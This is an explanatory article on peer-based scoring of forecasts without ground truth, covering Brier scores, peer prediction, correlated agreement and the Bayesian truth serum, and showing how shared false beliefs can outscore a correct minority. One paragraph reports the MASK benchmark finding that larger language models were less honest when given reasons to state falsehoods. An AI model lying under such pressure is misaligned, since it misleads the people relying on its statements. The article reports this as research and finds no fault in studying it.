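# Shared misconceptions and correlated errors in peer-based scoring of forecasts

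## How can a forecast be scored when nobody will ever check the answer?

Peer-based scoring is a way to grade forecasts and other judgements without knowing the right answer. The grader scores each report only by comparing it with reports from other people or other AI models. Since the early 2000s, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have designed many such methods for questions that lack a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that somebody can establish independently of the forecasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of them. Many come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, forecasters do best by reporting honestly. The proofs do not cover what happens when honest forecasters all make the same mistake.

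### Scoring against a known outcome

When the answer is known, a grader can use a scoring rule, a formula that takes a forecast and the outcome and returns a number. One of the most common comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who worried about forecasters "hedging", or issuing the forecast they thought would score best instead of the one they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that removes the incentive to hedge.

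In its modern form, which Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, sets out, the Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. An event that happened counts as 1 and an event that did not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance. If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its numbers are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

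Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, she expects an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports either 90% or 50%, she expects 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². She controls only the second term, which is zero when she reports what she believes. This result depends on squaring the errors. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so she would have a reason to exaggerate.

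*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Scoring forecasts against the outcome with a proper scoring rule rewards honesty whatever other forecasters do, since nobody else's forecast enters the formula. For that reason, Lehmann ranks proper scoring above every peer-based method whenever the truth is available. Checking against the outcome also exposes mistakes. Someone who sincerely believes 70% when the evidence supports 20% still has every reason to report 70%, but her scores will be visibly bad over a run of such forecasts.

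### Questions that never resolve

Many questions never produce an outcome to score a forecast against. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) wanted forecasts of how many lives various US government policies would save during the COVID-19 pandemic. The country either adopts a mask mandate or does not, so nobody observes how many people would have died under the other choice. Asking for two conditional forecasts, deaths if there is a mandate and deaths if there is none, does not solve this problem. A forecaster may expect governments to impose mandates mainly when an epidemic is already bad. She would then predict more deaths given a mandate, even though she believes that mandates save lives.

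Some outcomes will be known too late to grade or pay today's forecasters, such as the number of people pandemics will kill over the next century. Other facts stay hidden because only one person knows them. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use the example of a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax return. Even an outcome that is known in time can be useless for scoring. In Lehmann's example, an employee estimates the chance that her firm will go bankrupt next quarter. She cannot expect the firm to pay her if it does, so she may as well say zero.

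An organiser who will check only a few answers can still give forecasters an incentive to be honest by applying a proper score to those few. The small chance of a check multiplies the expected score by a constant, which does not change which report is best. Lehmann gives the example of ten scientific studies, of which researchers might repeat only one. The problem arises only for questions where the chance of a check is zero or too small for anyone to care about.

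### Other forecasters in place of the outcome

A forecast can be scored against other people's reports when the true answer is unavailable. The simplest version, output agreement, rewards people for giving the same answer. In the ESP Game, an online game from 2004, two players see the same image and score when they type the same word for it. The game collected labels for more than a hundred million images, according to Waggoner and Chen (2013) in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*.

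More elaborate methods try to reward something better than conformity. Peer prediction scores each report by how well it predicts a peer's report, or by how informative its agreement with that report is. The Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison to choose the group's answer, picking the option that gets more votes than people expected. Reciprocal scoring grades each forecaster by how close their forecast is to the median forecast of a separate group.

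Scoring forecasters against each other can encourage honesty because one person's opinion is evidence about another's. Suppose a journal editor who cannot judge a paper's quality sends it to two reviewers. Each reads it and forms an impression. This impression is the reviewer's signal, meaning what a forecaster privately observes or believes before reporting. Both signals come from the same paper, so they tend to be correlated, and a reviewer who liked it has some reason to expect that the other did too. A well-designed payment can use this correlation to make honest reporting more profitable than dishonest reporting.

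To work out the payments, designers usually assume a common prior. Before reading the paper, both reviewers assign the same probability to its being good, and they agree on how likely a good paper and a bad paper each are to make a good impression. They differ only in their signals. This assumption is convenient but not very believable. Weaver and Prelec doubt that people hold any view of others' opinions that isn't already influenced by their own, and they point out that respondents who agree on the answer still make quite different predictions about everyone else. But designers can't avoid making some assumption about how the forecasters' information is related. Waggoner and Chen proved that no method can give a strict incentive for truthfulness in every possible group unless its payments depend on that relationship. Their proof uses an expert who can distinguish two situations that look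 identical to her peers. The peers report the same thing in both, so comparing her report with theirs cannot give her a strict reason to reveal which situation she is in.

Even in theory, a common prior requires only that the forecasters start with the same beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong.

The remaining idea is equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody could earn more by changing only her own report. In a truthful equilibrium, honesty is each person's best choice provided that everyone else is honest. This is weaker than what the Brier score offers, because a forecaster now has to guess what the others will do, and other equilibria usually exist. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all name the same number of pandemic deaths for the coming century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick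 search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since anyone who names a different number forfeits the prize. Waggoner and Chen showed that almost all methods of this family have equilibria in which the reports carry no information. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that the untruthful equilibria of the original peer prediction method often pay more than the truthful one.

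### Truthful is not the same as accurate

Much of the research on these methods has gone into making the truthful equilibrium more attractive than other equilibria. Even if this work succeeds completely and every forecaster reports exactly what she believes, some or all of those beliefs may be false.

Designers of peer-based scores call a report "truthful" when it matches the forecaster's belief. An "accurate" report matches the ground truth, so a forecaster who honestly reports a false belief is truthful but inaccurate. Weaver and Prelec want answers to be carefully considered as well as honest, but they do not require them to be correct. They compare a low score under their method to a wrong answer on the SAT, the American college entrance test, because a wrong answer there does not show that the student meant to get it wrong.

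AI researchers make the same distinction, though with some confusion over terms. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the ground truth. They first put language models in situations that gave them a reason to state something false, then asked about the same facts neutrally to find out what each model believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Accuracy and honesty therefore differ in practice as well as in definition, and a measurement of one is a poor guide to the other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "dishonesty" for stating what one believes to be false and "incompetence" for stating something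 false that one believes to be true.

*Truthful AI* (2021) is the source most likely to confuse readers, because it defines a truthful system as one whose statements are (almost always) true. It calls a system "honest" if it says only what it believes, and "undeluded" if it believes only true things. Under those definitions, a sincere but mistaken forecaster is honest, deluded and not truthful, but she is fully truthful in the sense used in scoring, because she reports what she believes.

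### Shared misconceptions and their lookalikes

A shared misconception is a false belief that most or all of the forecasters sincerely hold. For example, every region of the tongue with taste buds can detect all the basic tastes, but many people learned at school that the tip tastes sweetness and the back tastes bitterness. If you ask a group about this, everyone may well give the schoolbook answer and expect the others to give it too. They agree because they all saw the same diagram, not because anyone is cheating or being lazy.

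Collusion can look the same as a shared misconception from the outside. Lehmann describes journal reviewers who turn down every draft they receive. Under a simple peer prediction scheme their reports always match, so they earn at least as much as honest reviewers would. The editor learns nothing, even though the reviewers may have a good idea of which papers deserve publication. People do collude when the game is easy enough. In an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran in 2014, online workers played a simplified peer prediction game over many rounds and soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while a comparison group on flat pay reported more truthfully. Lehmann cautions that the set-up favoured flat pay, because gaming was unusually simple and honesty took no effort. An organiser can fight collusion by keeping forecasters anonymous, pairing them at random or changing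 the payments. These measures target people who report something other than what they believe, so they don't help at the dinner table, where everyone reports their real belief.

Lazy agreement does not require collusion. A player in an image-labelling game recognises an Iberian lynx, doubts that her partner will, and types "lynx". Her answer is true, but it leaves out the part that only she knew. Anna, Bob and Charlie all answering zero is a more extreme case, in which nobody bothers to find anything out. In both cases, people have the knowledge or could get it with some work, but the payment does not lead them to report it. Better incentives might, but they would not help people who have already looked the matter up in a source that misled all of them.

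Honest, hard-working forecasters can still make random errors, but if those errors are independent, averaging partly cancels them. Suppose twenty-five people guess the number of sweets in a jar, and each is typically off by 50, some too high and some too low. The average guess is typically off by only about 10 (50 divided by the square root of 25), and more guessers would shrink that further. If thick glass makes the jar look fuller than it is and adds 40 to everyone's guess, a thousand more guessers would reduce the random error in the average but still leave it about 40 too high. The formal model behind reciprocal scoring excludes this kind of shared error by assuming that each forecaster's information is an independent draw centred on the true value.

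Karger and colleagues consider several ways their method could fail. Forecasters might shade their reports to fit a bias they expect in others, ignore information that only they have, put in too little effort, or cheat. In each case, forecasters fail to report what they believe or could have found out. An organiser could prevent all of these failures and still have every forecaster sincerely report a shared misconception such as the tongue map.

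When the outcome is known, the same scoring formula rewards honest forecasts and exposes mistaken ones. Peer-based scoring is designed to reward honesty without a known outcome, but it may not expose a false belief that forecasters share. It might give those who hold the belief higher scores than a lone dissenter who is right. The scores might be the same whether the belief is true or false. Or the pattern of reports might reveal the error.

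## What does peer prediction pay for when most forecasters share a false belief?

Peer prediction can pay people more for sharing a popular false belief than for knowing the truth. An invented yes-or-no quiz shows how large the difference can be. On 80% of the questions, 90% of the players believe the right answer. The other 20% are about common myths, and on those only 10% of the players believe the right answer. "Yes" and "no" are correct equally often in both groups of questions. The players form their beliefs about each question independently of one another.

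Nora knows every answer. Peter always believes what most people believe, which is right 80% of the time. For now, suppose everyone reports honestly.

### Paying for a match

Suppose output agreement awards one point for matching a randomly chosen peer. On an ordinary question, Nora and Peter each have a 90% chance of a match. On a myth, Peter's chance is still 90%, but Nora's falls to 10%. Over the whole quiz, Nora expects 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 points per question, and Peter expects 0.90.

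Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, showed that an organiser who pays for matching reports can expect to collect common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, all know that the others know, and so on. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" is falling back on common knowledge. Their theorem guarantees, for any question and any payment that shrinks as the two reports move apart, a strict equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that common knowledge supports. The players must share a common prior, but the theorem assumes nothing else about their information, and the organiser need not know anything about it.

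In the model, players learn only true facts about the world, so a false belief can enter only through the common prior. Suppose everyone starts out 95% sure that only the tip of the tongue detects sweetness, and most people never learn anything more about it. Then the best answer that common knowledge supports is the false one, and both players giving it is a strict equilibrium.

Now suppose one player is a physiologist who has learned that the map is wrong. Her partner doesn't know she has learned this, so it isn't common knowledge. In this equilibrium she gives the schoolbook answer too, and she would lose money by correcting it. Output agreement therefore elicits the myth even from someone who knows it is false. Waggoner and Chen point out that common knowledge depends on who is playing, so a panel of experts may give much better answers. A panel of physiologists would do well on this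 question. But this remedy works only if the organiser can find people who don't share the error.

The players can even settle on a false report when both know the truth. Waggoner and Chen give an example with three possible situations. The right answer is A in situation 1 (40% probability) and B in situations 2 (35%) and 3 (25%). One player, Tom, can tell only whether situation 1 holds. The other, Ines, can tell only whether situation 3 holds. Each first plans to report whichever answer seems more likely.

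When Ines knows only that it is situation 1 or 2, A has a 53% chance of being right, so she plans to say A. Tom works this out, and when he knows that the answer is B, he thinks there is a 58% chance that it is situation 2 and that Ines will say A. He therefore says A as well, so he now always says A, and Ines has no reason ever to say B. In situation 3, both players report A even though both are certain that the answer is B. This doesn't happen if the organiser asks for the average value of some quantity and penalises the squared distance between the two reports. The same back-and-forth reasoning then leads to the average that common knowledge supports.

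Matching also goes wrong when people's impressions are finer than the reports they can give. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who should mark an essay "high" if its quality is above a threshold set slightly higher than average. A grader whose impression is just above the threshold thinks a peer's is more likely to be below it, so she marks the essay "low" to match. This raises the effective threshold. The same reasoning applies to the new threshold, and the graders drift towards marking every essay "low".

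### Scoring the prediction behind a report

Suppose an eBay buyer has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She will probably still expect the next buyer to be happy, so if the site pays her for matching the next review, she has a financial incentive to keep her complaint to herself. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the original peer prediction method to solve this problem.

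The organiser starts with a prior over types of product and, for each type, the probability that it makes a good or bad impression. When a rater reports her impression, the organiser uses Bayes' rule to predict another rater's impression. He then scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule, using the other rater's report as the outcome. The rater only has to report what she thought of the product.

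Miller and colleagues illustrate peer prediction with two equally likely types of product. The better type makes a good impression 85% of the time and the worse type 45% of the time. A rater with a bad impression should put the chance that her peer's impression is good at 54%. If the organiser paid for matching reports, she would do better to lie and report a good impression. Peer prediction instead scores the forecast of her peer's report that her own report implies. Reporting "bad" implies the 54% she believes, while reporting "good" implies 71%. With a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, she expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from lying.

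The theorem guarantees that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium if the raters have a common prior that the organiser knows, their impressions are independent once the product's type is fixed, and different impressions lead to different predictions about a peer. The last condition nearly always holds in this model.

In the proof, the peer's report is the outcome to be predicted, just as rain is when a weather forecast is graded with the Brier score. The rater therefore does best by giving her honest prediction of the peer's report, whether or not the peer is right. Even a product's "type" need not reflect its quality, because Miller and colleagues count two products as different types when they produce different distributions of impressions. The better type in their example could be "well made" or merely "well advertised" without changing any of the numbers.

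The quiz fits this model if the hidden type is the popular answer, because given that answer, each player independently believes it with a probability of 90%. The correct answer can't be the type, because the players' errors on the myths are correlated even given the correct answer. An organiser who knows how the players' beliefs are related will calculate that two of them agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and so will turn each "yes" into an 82% forecast that the peer will say "yes". With the logarithmic score, Peter expects −0.35 per question, Nora −0.59, and a player who tosses a coin −0.96. Nora's knowledge therefore earns her a better score than guessing would, but a worse one than Peter gets for his conventional opinions.

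Miller and colleagues also show that an organiser can motivate raters to work harder by increasing the payments, because a rater who gathers more evidence can predict her peers better. In the quiz, larger payments would motivate a player to find out what most people believe. If she kept researching until she discovered that a popular answer was false, and reported this honestly, the extra work would lower her score.

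### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents a scoring method designed to stop workers from earning money by giving the same answer to everything. Each worker answers several questions and gets one point for agreeing with a peer on the same question. The method then subtracts the probability that the two would agree if each answered at random with their usual proportions of "yes" and "no", which the organiser estimates from their answers to other questions. Two workers who always say "yes" would agree with probability one, so the method subtracts the whole point and they score zero. Workers who answer by tossing coins also average zero.

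Dasgupta and Ghosh's model assumes that each question has a correct yes-or-no answer. Workers are right half the time without effort and at least half the time with it, and their errors are independent given the correct answer. Under these assumptions, everyone making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives workers a higher payoff. The organiser does not need to know how accurate anyone is. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that a worker's expected score rises with her accuracy if her peer is right more than half the time. Of all the results in this section, this comes closest to guaranteeing that the score rewards knowing the truth.

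In the quiz, an average player is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Players say "yes" to half the questions, so two players' answers to different questions agree half the time by chance. Subtracting this 0.5 from their matching rates gives Nora 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24 and Peter 0.90 − 0.5 = 0.40. The table adds three other players.

| Player | How often right | How often a peer agrees | Expected score |
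|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, who always holds the popular belief | 80% | 90% | 0.40 |
| An average player | 74% | 82% | 0.32 |
| Nora, who is always right | 100% | 74% | 0.24 |
| A player whose mistakes fall at random | 80% | 64.4% | 0.144 |
| A player who always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Nora scores below the average player, even though nobody in the quiz knows more than she does. Peter's expected score is 0.40 on both the ordinary questions and the myths. Nora's is also 0.40 on the ordinary questions, but on the myths it is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40.

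Peter and the player whose mistakes fall at random are equally accurate, but Peter's expected score is nearly three times as high because he makes the same mistakes as everyone else. The theorem doesn't apply to the quiz because Dasgupta and Ghosh's model lets a worker's accuracy depend on whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", but not on whether the question concerns a myth. They suggest screening workers on questions with known answers to check that each is right more than half the time. The players in the quiz would pass, since they are right 74% of the time.

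More generally, suppose myths make up a share m of the questions and a proportion a of the players hold the popular belief on every question. Peter's lead over Nora is m(2a − 1), which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the quiz. He leads whenever there are any myths and most players believe them, and his lead grows as the myths become more common or more widely believed. Nora's score is (a − ½)(1 − 2m), which reaches zero when half the questions are myths and becomes negative beyond that.

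The method would still pay people for following popular opinion if that opinion were wrong on most of the questions. Two workers who are each wrong 90% of the time expect the same score as two who are each right 90% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out this case by assuming that effort makes people right at least half the time, but nobody could confirm that assumption from the scores.

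Suppose there is some chance, however small, that one of the workers on each question is a trusted person who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that effort and honesty then become essentially the only equilibrium. A small chance is enough to deal with laziness and collusion, but not with myths. Even if the trusted person were always right, Nora would overtake Peter only if the organiser used that person for more than 44% of the comparisons.

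Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for a constant answer but not for a shared myth, because a myth sways answers on some questions and not others. The method measures how far two people's answers rise and fall together from one question to the next. If someone always says "yes", her answers don't vary, so they can't vary with anyone else's. If all the players lean slightly towards "yes" on every question, the lean adds equally to agreement on the same question and agreement across different questions, so the subtraction cancels it.

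Myths push people towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. Many people would wrongly say "yes" if asked whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and "no" if asked whether the tip of the tongue can taste bitterness. Like people who share knowledge, people who share these myths therefore agree with each other on each question, but only at the chance rate when the organiser compares answers to different questions.

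In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two possible answers, where rewarding only exact matches can encourage dishonest reports. If an essay that one grader would give 1 out of 5 often gets a 2 from another, both graders can score higher by reporting 1 whenever they think it deserves a 1 or a 2. Under exact matching, honest reports score best only if each signal a grader receives makes every other signal less likely for a peer. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

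Their solution, correlated agreement, starts with a table of all possible pairs of signals. Each entry is the probability that two people receive that pair on the same question, minus the probability that they would receive it if their signals were unrelated. Any pair with a positive entry counts as a match, so a 1 and a 2 can match. As before, the organiser subtracts the matches between answers to different questions.

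Honest players then have an expected score equal to the sum of the positive entries. No other way of reporting gives a higher expected score, because each entry counts once or not at all, and honest reporting already counts every positive entry and no negative ones. A player who ignores her signal has an expected score of zero, since the entries in each row of the table add up to zero. The theorem assumes that the questions are interchangeable before anyone sees them and that the organiser knows which entries are positive, though he can estimate this from the reports if there are enough questions.

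The quiz satisfies these assumptions because they don't depend on which answers are correct. Two average players both believe "yes" on 41% of the questions, compared with 25% if their beliefs were unrelated. That gives an entry of 0.16 for "yes" with "yes", and another 0.16 for "no" with "no", which add up to 0.32, the average player's score in the table above. The theorem is correct, and among ordinary players honest reporting earns the highest score, even though their honest reports are a mixture of facts and myths.

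### Honest reports without the truth

People who defend peer prediction can reply that its theorems guarantee only truthful reports, not accurate ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh similarly describe the earlier methods as designed for settings that may have no ground truth, with the aim of collecting people's real observations, "whatever they are". This reply fully answers the objection for a restaurant survey. If every diner sincerely dislikes the food, a restaurant guide should report that, and there is no hidden fact about the food that they could all have missed.

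The reply is also right about the proofs. The quiz violates one of Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumptions, which breaks only the link they draw between accuracy and pay. But when a question has a correct answer, organisers are likely to want two things from the scores that the proofs don't provide.

The theorems don't provide a way to tell who is good at forecasting. They show that the honest report scores best among those a single player could make, but not that a player with a higher score knows more than one with a lower score. An organiser who invited back only the players with above-average scores would keep Peter and lose Nora.

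Organisers also want honesty from people who know that the crowd is wrong, but the defence of peer prediction is weaker than it looks in this case. Suppose Nora considers herself an average forecaster. Whatever she believes about a question, she expects 82% of her peers to agree with her, so honesty looks like her best choice. She will answer honestly, but she will be underpaid when she is right and most of her peers share a false belief.

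If Nora knows which questions are myths, she can score higher by lying. On each myth, the popular answer has an expected score of 0.40 and the true one −0.40, so giving the popular answer to every myth raises her overall score from 0.24 to 0.40. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that a player's signal is simply "yes" or "no". Nora knows both that the answer is "yes" and that most people will say "no", so the guarantee of honesty doesn't cover her, even though her report would be the most useful.

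An organiser could try to fix this by offering more options, such as "yes, though most people say no". Correlated agreement would count that report as a match for a plain "no", since the two tend to occur on the same questions. Nora could then tell the truth without lowering her expected score. But a plain "no" would earn her the same expected score, because both reports match the same answers from her peers, so she would have no incentive to share what she knows. Shnayder and colleagues prove that when two signals overlap in this way, no multi-task score that relies only on which signals tend to occur together can guarantee that honest reports score strictly higher than reports that merge the two.

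## When can a Bayesian truth serum rescue a correct minority?

Peer prediction gave Nora no credit for knowing when most players would be wrong. The Bayesian truth serum can give such credit, because each person also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Someone in Nora's position can score higher than the majority, provided the majority underestimates how many people disagree with it.

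### Paying for answers that are more common than predicted

Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, write the score as the sum of two parts. For someone who gives answer k, it is

score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of the group that gave answer k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y_j is the person's own prediction for answer j. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so predictions of 10% and 40% give 20%.) The first part is the information score, which is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted and negative if less common. The second part is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

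Suppose an organiser asks a large group whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra, but 65% say yes, and each of them predicts that 80% of the group will say yes. The other 35% correctly say no, and each of them predicts that 70% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 0.2^0.65 × 0.3^0.35, or about 23%. The actual share is 35%, so everyone who said no gets an information score of ln(0.35/0.23) = +0.42. "Yes" has a predicted share of 76% and an actual share of 65%, so everyone who said yes gets −0.16.

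The prediction scores are small, at −0.06 for those who said yes and −0.01 for those who said no. The totals are therefore −0.22 for the mistaken majority and +0.41 for the correct minority. Under output agreement, the majority would have earned nearly twice as much as the minority.

The scores always average zero across the group. The average information score is Σ x_k ln(x_k/ȳ_k), and the average prediction score is the same sum with the fraction inverted, so they cancel. In this example, the people who know about Canberra earn their money at the expense of those who don't.

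### Why honesty is an equilibrium

People maximize their expected prediction score by predicting honestly, because the score is a strictly proper logarithmic scoring rule with the group's actual answers as the outcome. This only requires the group to be large enough that one person's answer hardly changes the share of people giving each answer.

As in peer prediction, the incentive to give an honest answer comes from treating one's own opinion as evidence about other people's. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). In this example, 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures, but nobody knows for certain which one applies.

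Suppose it is equally likely that 60% or 90% of people will say yes. A woman who thinks the answer is no should treat her own doubt as evidence that doubters are fairly common. By Bayes' rule, she puts an 80% chance on the 60% figure and predicts that 66% of people will say yes. A man who thinks the answer is yes predicts 78%. Each expects their own answer to be more common than the other does.

If everyone else is honest, the woman expects an information score of +0.17 from saying no and −0.12 from saying yes. The man expects +0.02 from saying yes and −0.33 from saying no. Both do best by being honest, even though the woman is sure she is in the minority.

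The general proof shows that the information score is a form of logarithmic score. A peer who gave answer j predicts that the share of people giving answer k will equal the probability of k given j. The actual share is the probability of k given the true pattern of opinion in the group. By Bayes' rule, the actual share divided by her prediction is the factor by which hearing answer k would multiply her probability for that true pattern. The information score is the average logarithm of this factor over all peers. Choosing an answer is therefore like choosing what to tell a random peer and being scored on how much probability she then gives to the true pattern. Because the logarithmic score is proper, people do best by telling her what they think.

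The "truth" in this proof is the share of people who hold each opinion. The location of Pennsylvania's capital matters only if it affects those shares.

The proof requires a common prior because each person has to work out what her peers will predict. Suppose a woman believes that 10% of people share her opinion, but that everyone else thinks the figure is 20%. She expects her honest answer to be less common than predicted, so she would do better to give a different one. A common prior rules this out because she and her peers start from the same estimate, and the only information she can add is her own opinion, which should raise her estimate above theirs.

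Unlike the original peer prediction method, the truth serum does not require the organiser to know the prior, because people's answers and predictions reveal it. Lehmann points out that an organiser could use those answers and predictions to check whether everyone has the same prior, but he found no study that reported doing this. He also describes a 2019 survey of energy experts by Zhou and colleagues. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% scored well, but those who predicted something in between had negative scores. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the method's assumptions did not hold.

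### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec and colleagues proposed, picks the option whose share of the vote is higher than the average prediction. (The truth serum uses the geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average, so the two methods can disagree in close cases.)

In the Philadelphia example, respondents predict on average that 73% will vote "yes", but only 60% do, so the rule picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be 77% and the actual "yes" vote would be 90%, so the rule would pick "yes". A majority vote would pick "yes" in both cases.

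For questions with two options, Prelec and colleagues proved that the group will underestimate the vote for the correct answer unless everybody votes for it. An answer gets more votes if it is right than it would if it were wrong. People who are unsure whether it is right predict a share between those two values, so they underestimate the vote for the correct answer and overestimate the vote for the wrong one.

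Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict the vote. Prelec and colleagues show this with simplified models in which people reason perfectly about two questions. One question is about Philadelphia, and the other is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
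| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |

An organiser who saw only votes and confidence could not tell these questions apart. People's predictions of the vote differ because, before consulting their own evidence, they all start from shared odds of 7 to 5 in favour of Philadelphia and 2 to 1 against Columbia. The group therefore expects many people to say yes to Philadelphia, but expects fewer to say yes to Columbia than actually do.

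With three or more options, more than one answer may get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues use a more complicated formula for these questions and assume that the people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. This assumption can be false, because someone who thinks A is 45% likely and B is 55% likely will choose B, while someone who gives A 40% and two other options 30% each will choose A. If A is correct, the person who chose B gave the correct answer a higher probability than the person who chose A did.

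### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups, of 51, 32 and 33 people from MIT and Princeton, judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Thirty-nine online workers answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions, which the researchers had selected so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 80 pictures were cancerous, and biopsies provided the correct answers. Art professionals and MIT graduate students with no training in art estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

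The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across all items, and 48% fewer on state capitals. People who wrongly said that Philadelphia was Pennsylvania's capital thought almost everyone would agree with them, while those who correctly said it was not the capital expected to be outnumbered.

The rule made only 14% fewer errors on the trivia questions. For 81% of them, the average prediction put between 40% and 60% of the vote on each side, compared with only 22% of items in the other studies. When the predicted vote is close to 50–50, the most popular answer is usually also the surprisingly popular one, so the rule rarely changes the result.

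The art study shows how shared knowledge can mislead a majority. Most artworks are cheap, so it is reasonable for someone who doesn't recognise a painting to guess a low price. When a whole panel does this, the vote counts the same background knowledge once for every member. The average professional had a 30% chance of saying that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel said so only 10% of the time. Because panel members expected few votes for high prices, the surprisingly popular rule needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

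Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method selects the best answer given the respondents' evidence. They acknowledge that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest stating this limit in the question, for example by asking whether global warming above some level is more likely than not "given current evidence".

### When the majority expects some dissent

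In the Sydney example, the mistaken majority also underestimated how many people would say no, expecting 20% when 35% did. Without that underestimate, the correct minority can lose.

Suppose an organiser asks whether only the back of the tongue can taste bitterness. This time 97% wrongly say yes, and everyone predicts that 95% will. The 3% who correctly say no get an information score of ln(0.03/0.05) = −0.51, the majority gets +0.02, and the surprisingly popular rule picks "yes". If the votes were the same but everyone had predicted 98%, the minority would have scored +0.41 and the rule would have picked "no".

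The minority's own predictions hardly matter here, because the majority makes 97% of the predictions that go into the mean. Even if the 3% had each predicted that only 1% of people would say no, they would still have scored −0.46.

The people in this example could be reasoning sensibly. Suppose a man is 88% sure that the schoolbook map is right. He thinks 97% of people would say yes if it were right. If it were wrong, he assumes the news would have spread enough that only 80% would say yes. His prediction is 0.88 × 97% + 0.12 × 80%, or 95%. In fact the map is wrong and the news has hardly spread. Prelec and colleagues' theorem excludes this kind of error by assuming that people know how the vote would look if they were wrong.

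The quiz from the previous section has a similar problem. Ordinary players expect 82% of people to agree with them even on a myth, where only 10% give the right answer. The right answer's predicted share is about 21%, so Nora's information score is −0.74, while her opponents score +0.24. Nora would have scored +0.62 if the mistaken 90% had expected 95% agreement and the other 10% had correctly predicted their own share.

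An organiser can rescue a correct minority only if some people know the truth and the mistaken majority underestimates how many do. State capitals are a nearly ideal subject because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually also know why others say Philadelphia, while people who have never heard of Harrisburg have little reason to expect much disagreement.

Even when these conditions hold, the rule can rescue a mistaken minority. If 35% of a group believes a false rumour and everyone else thinks that few people do, the believers can score +0.42, the same as the people who knew about Canberra. This cannot happen in the ideal model, because a false answer always gets fewer votes there than people predict, but real people may underestimate how many others believe a rumour.

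### When everyone agrees

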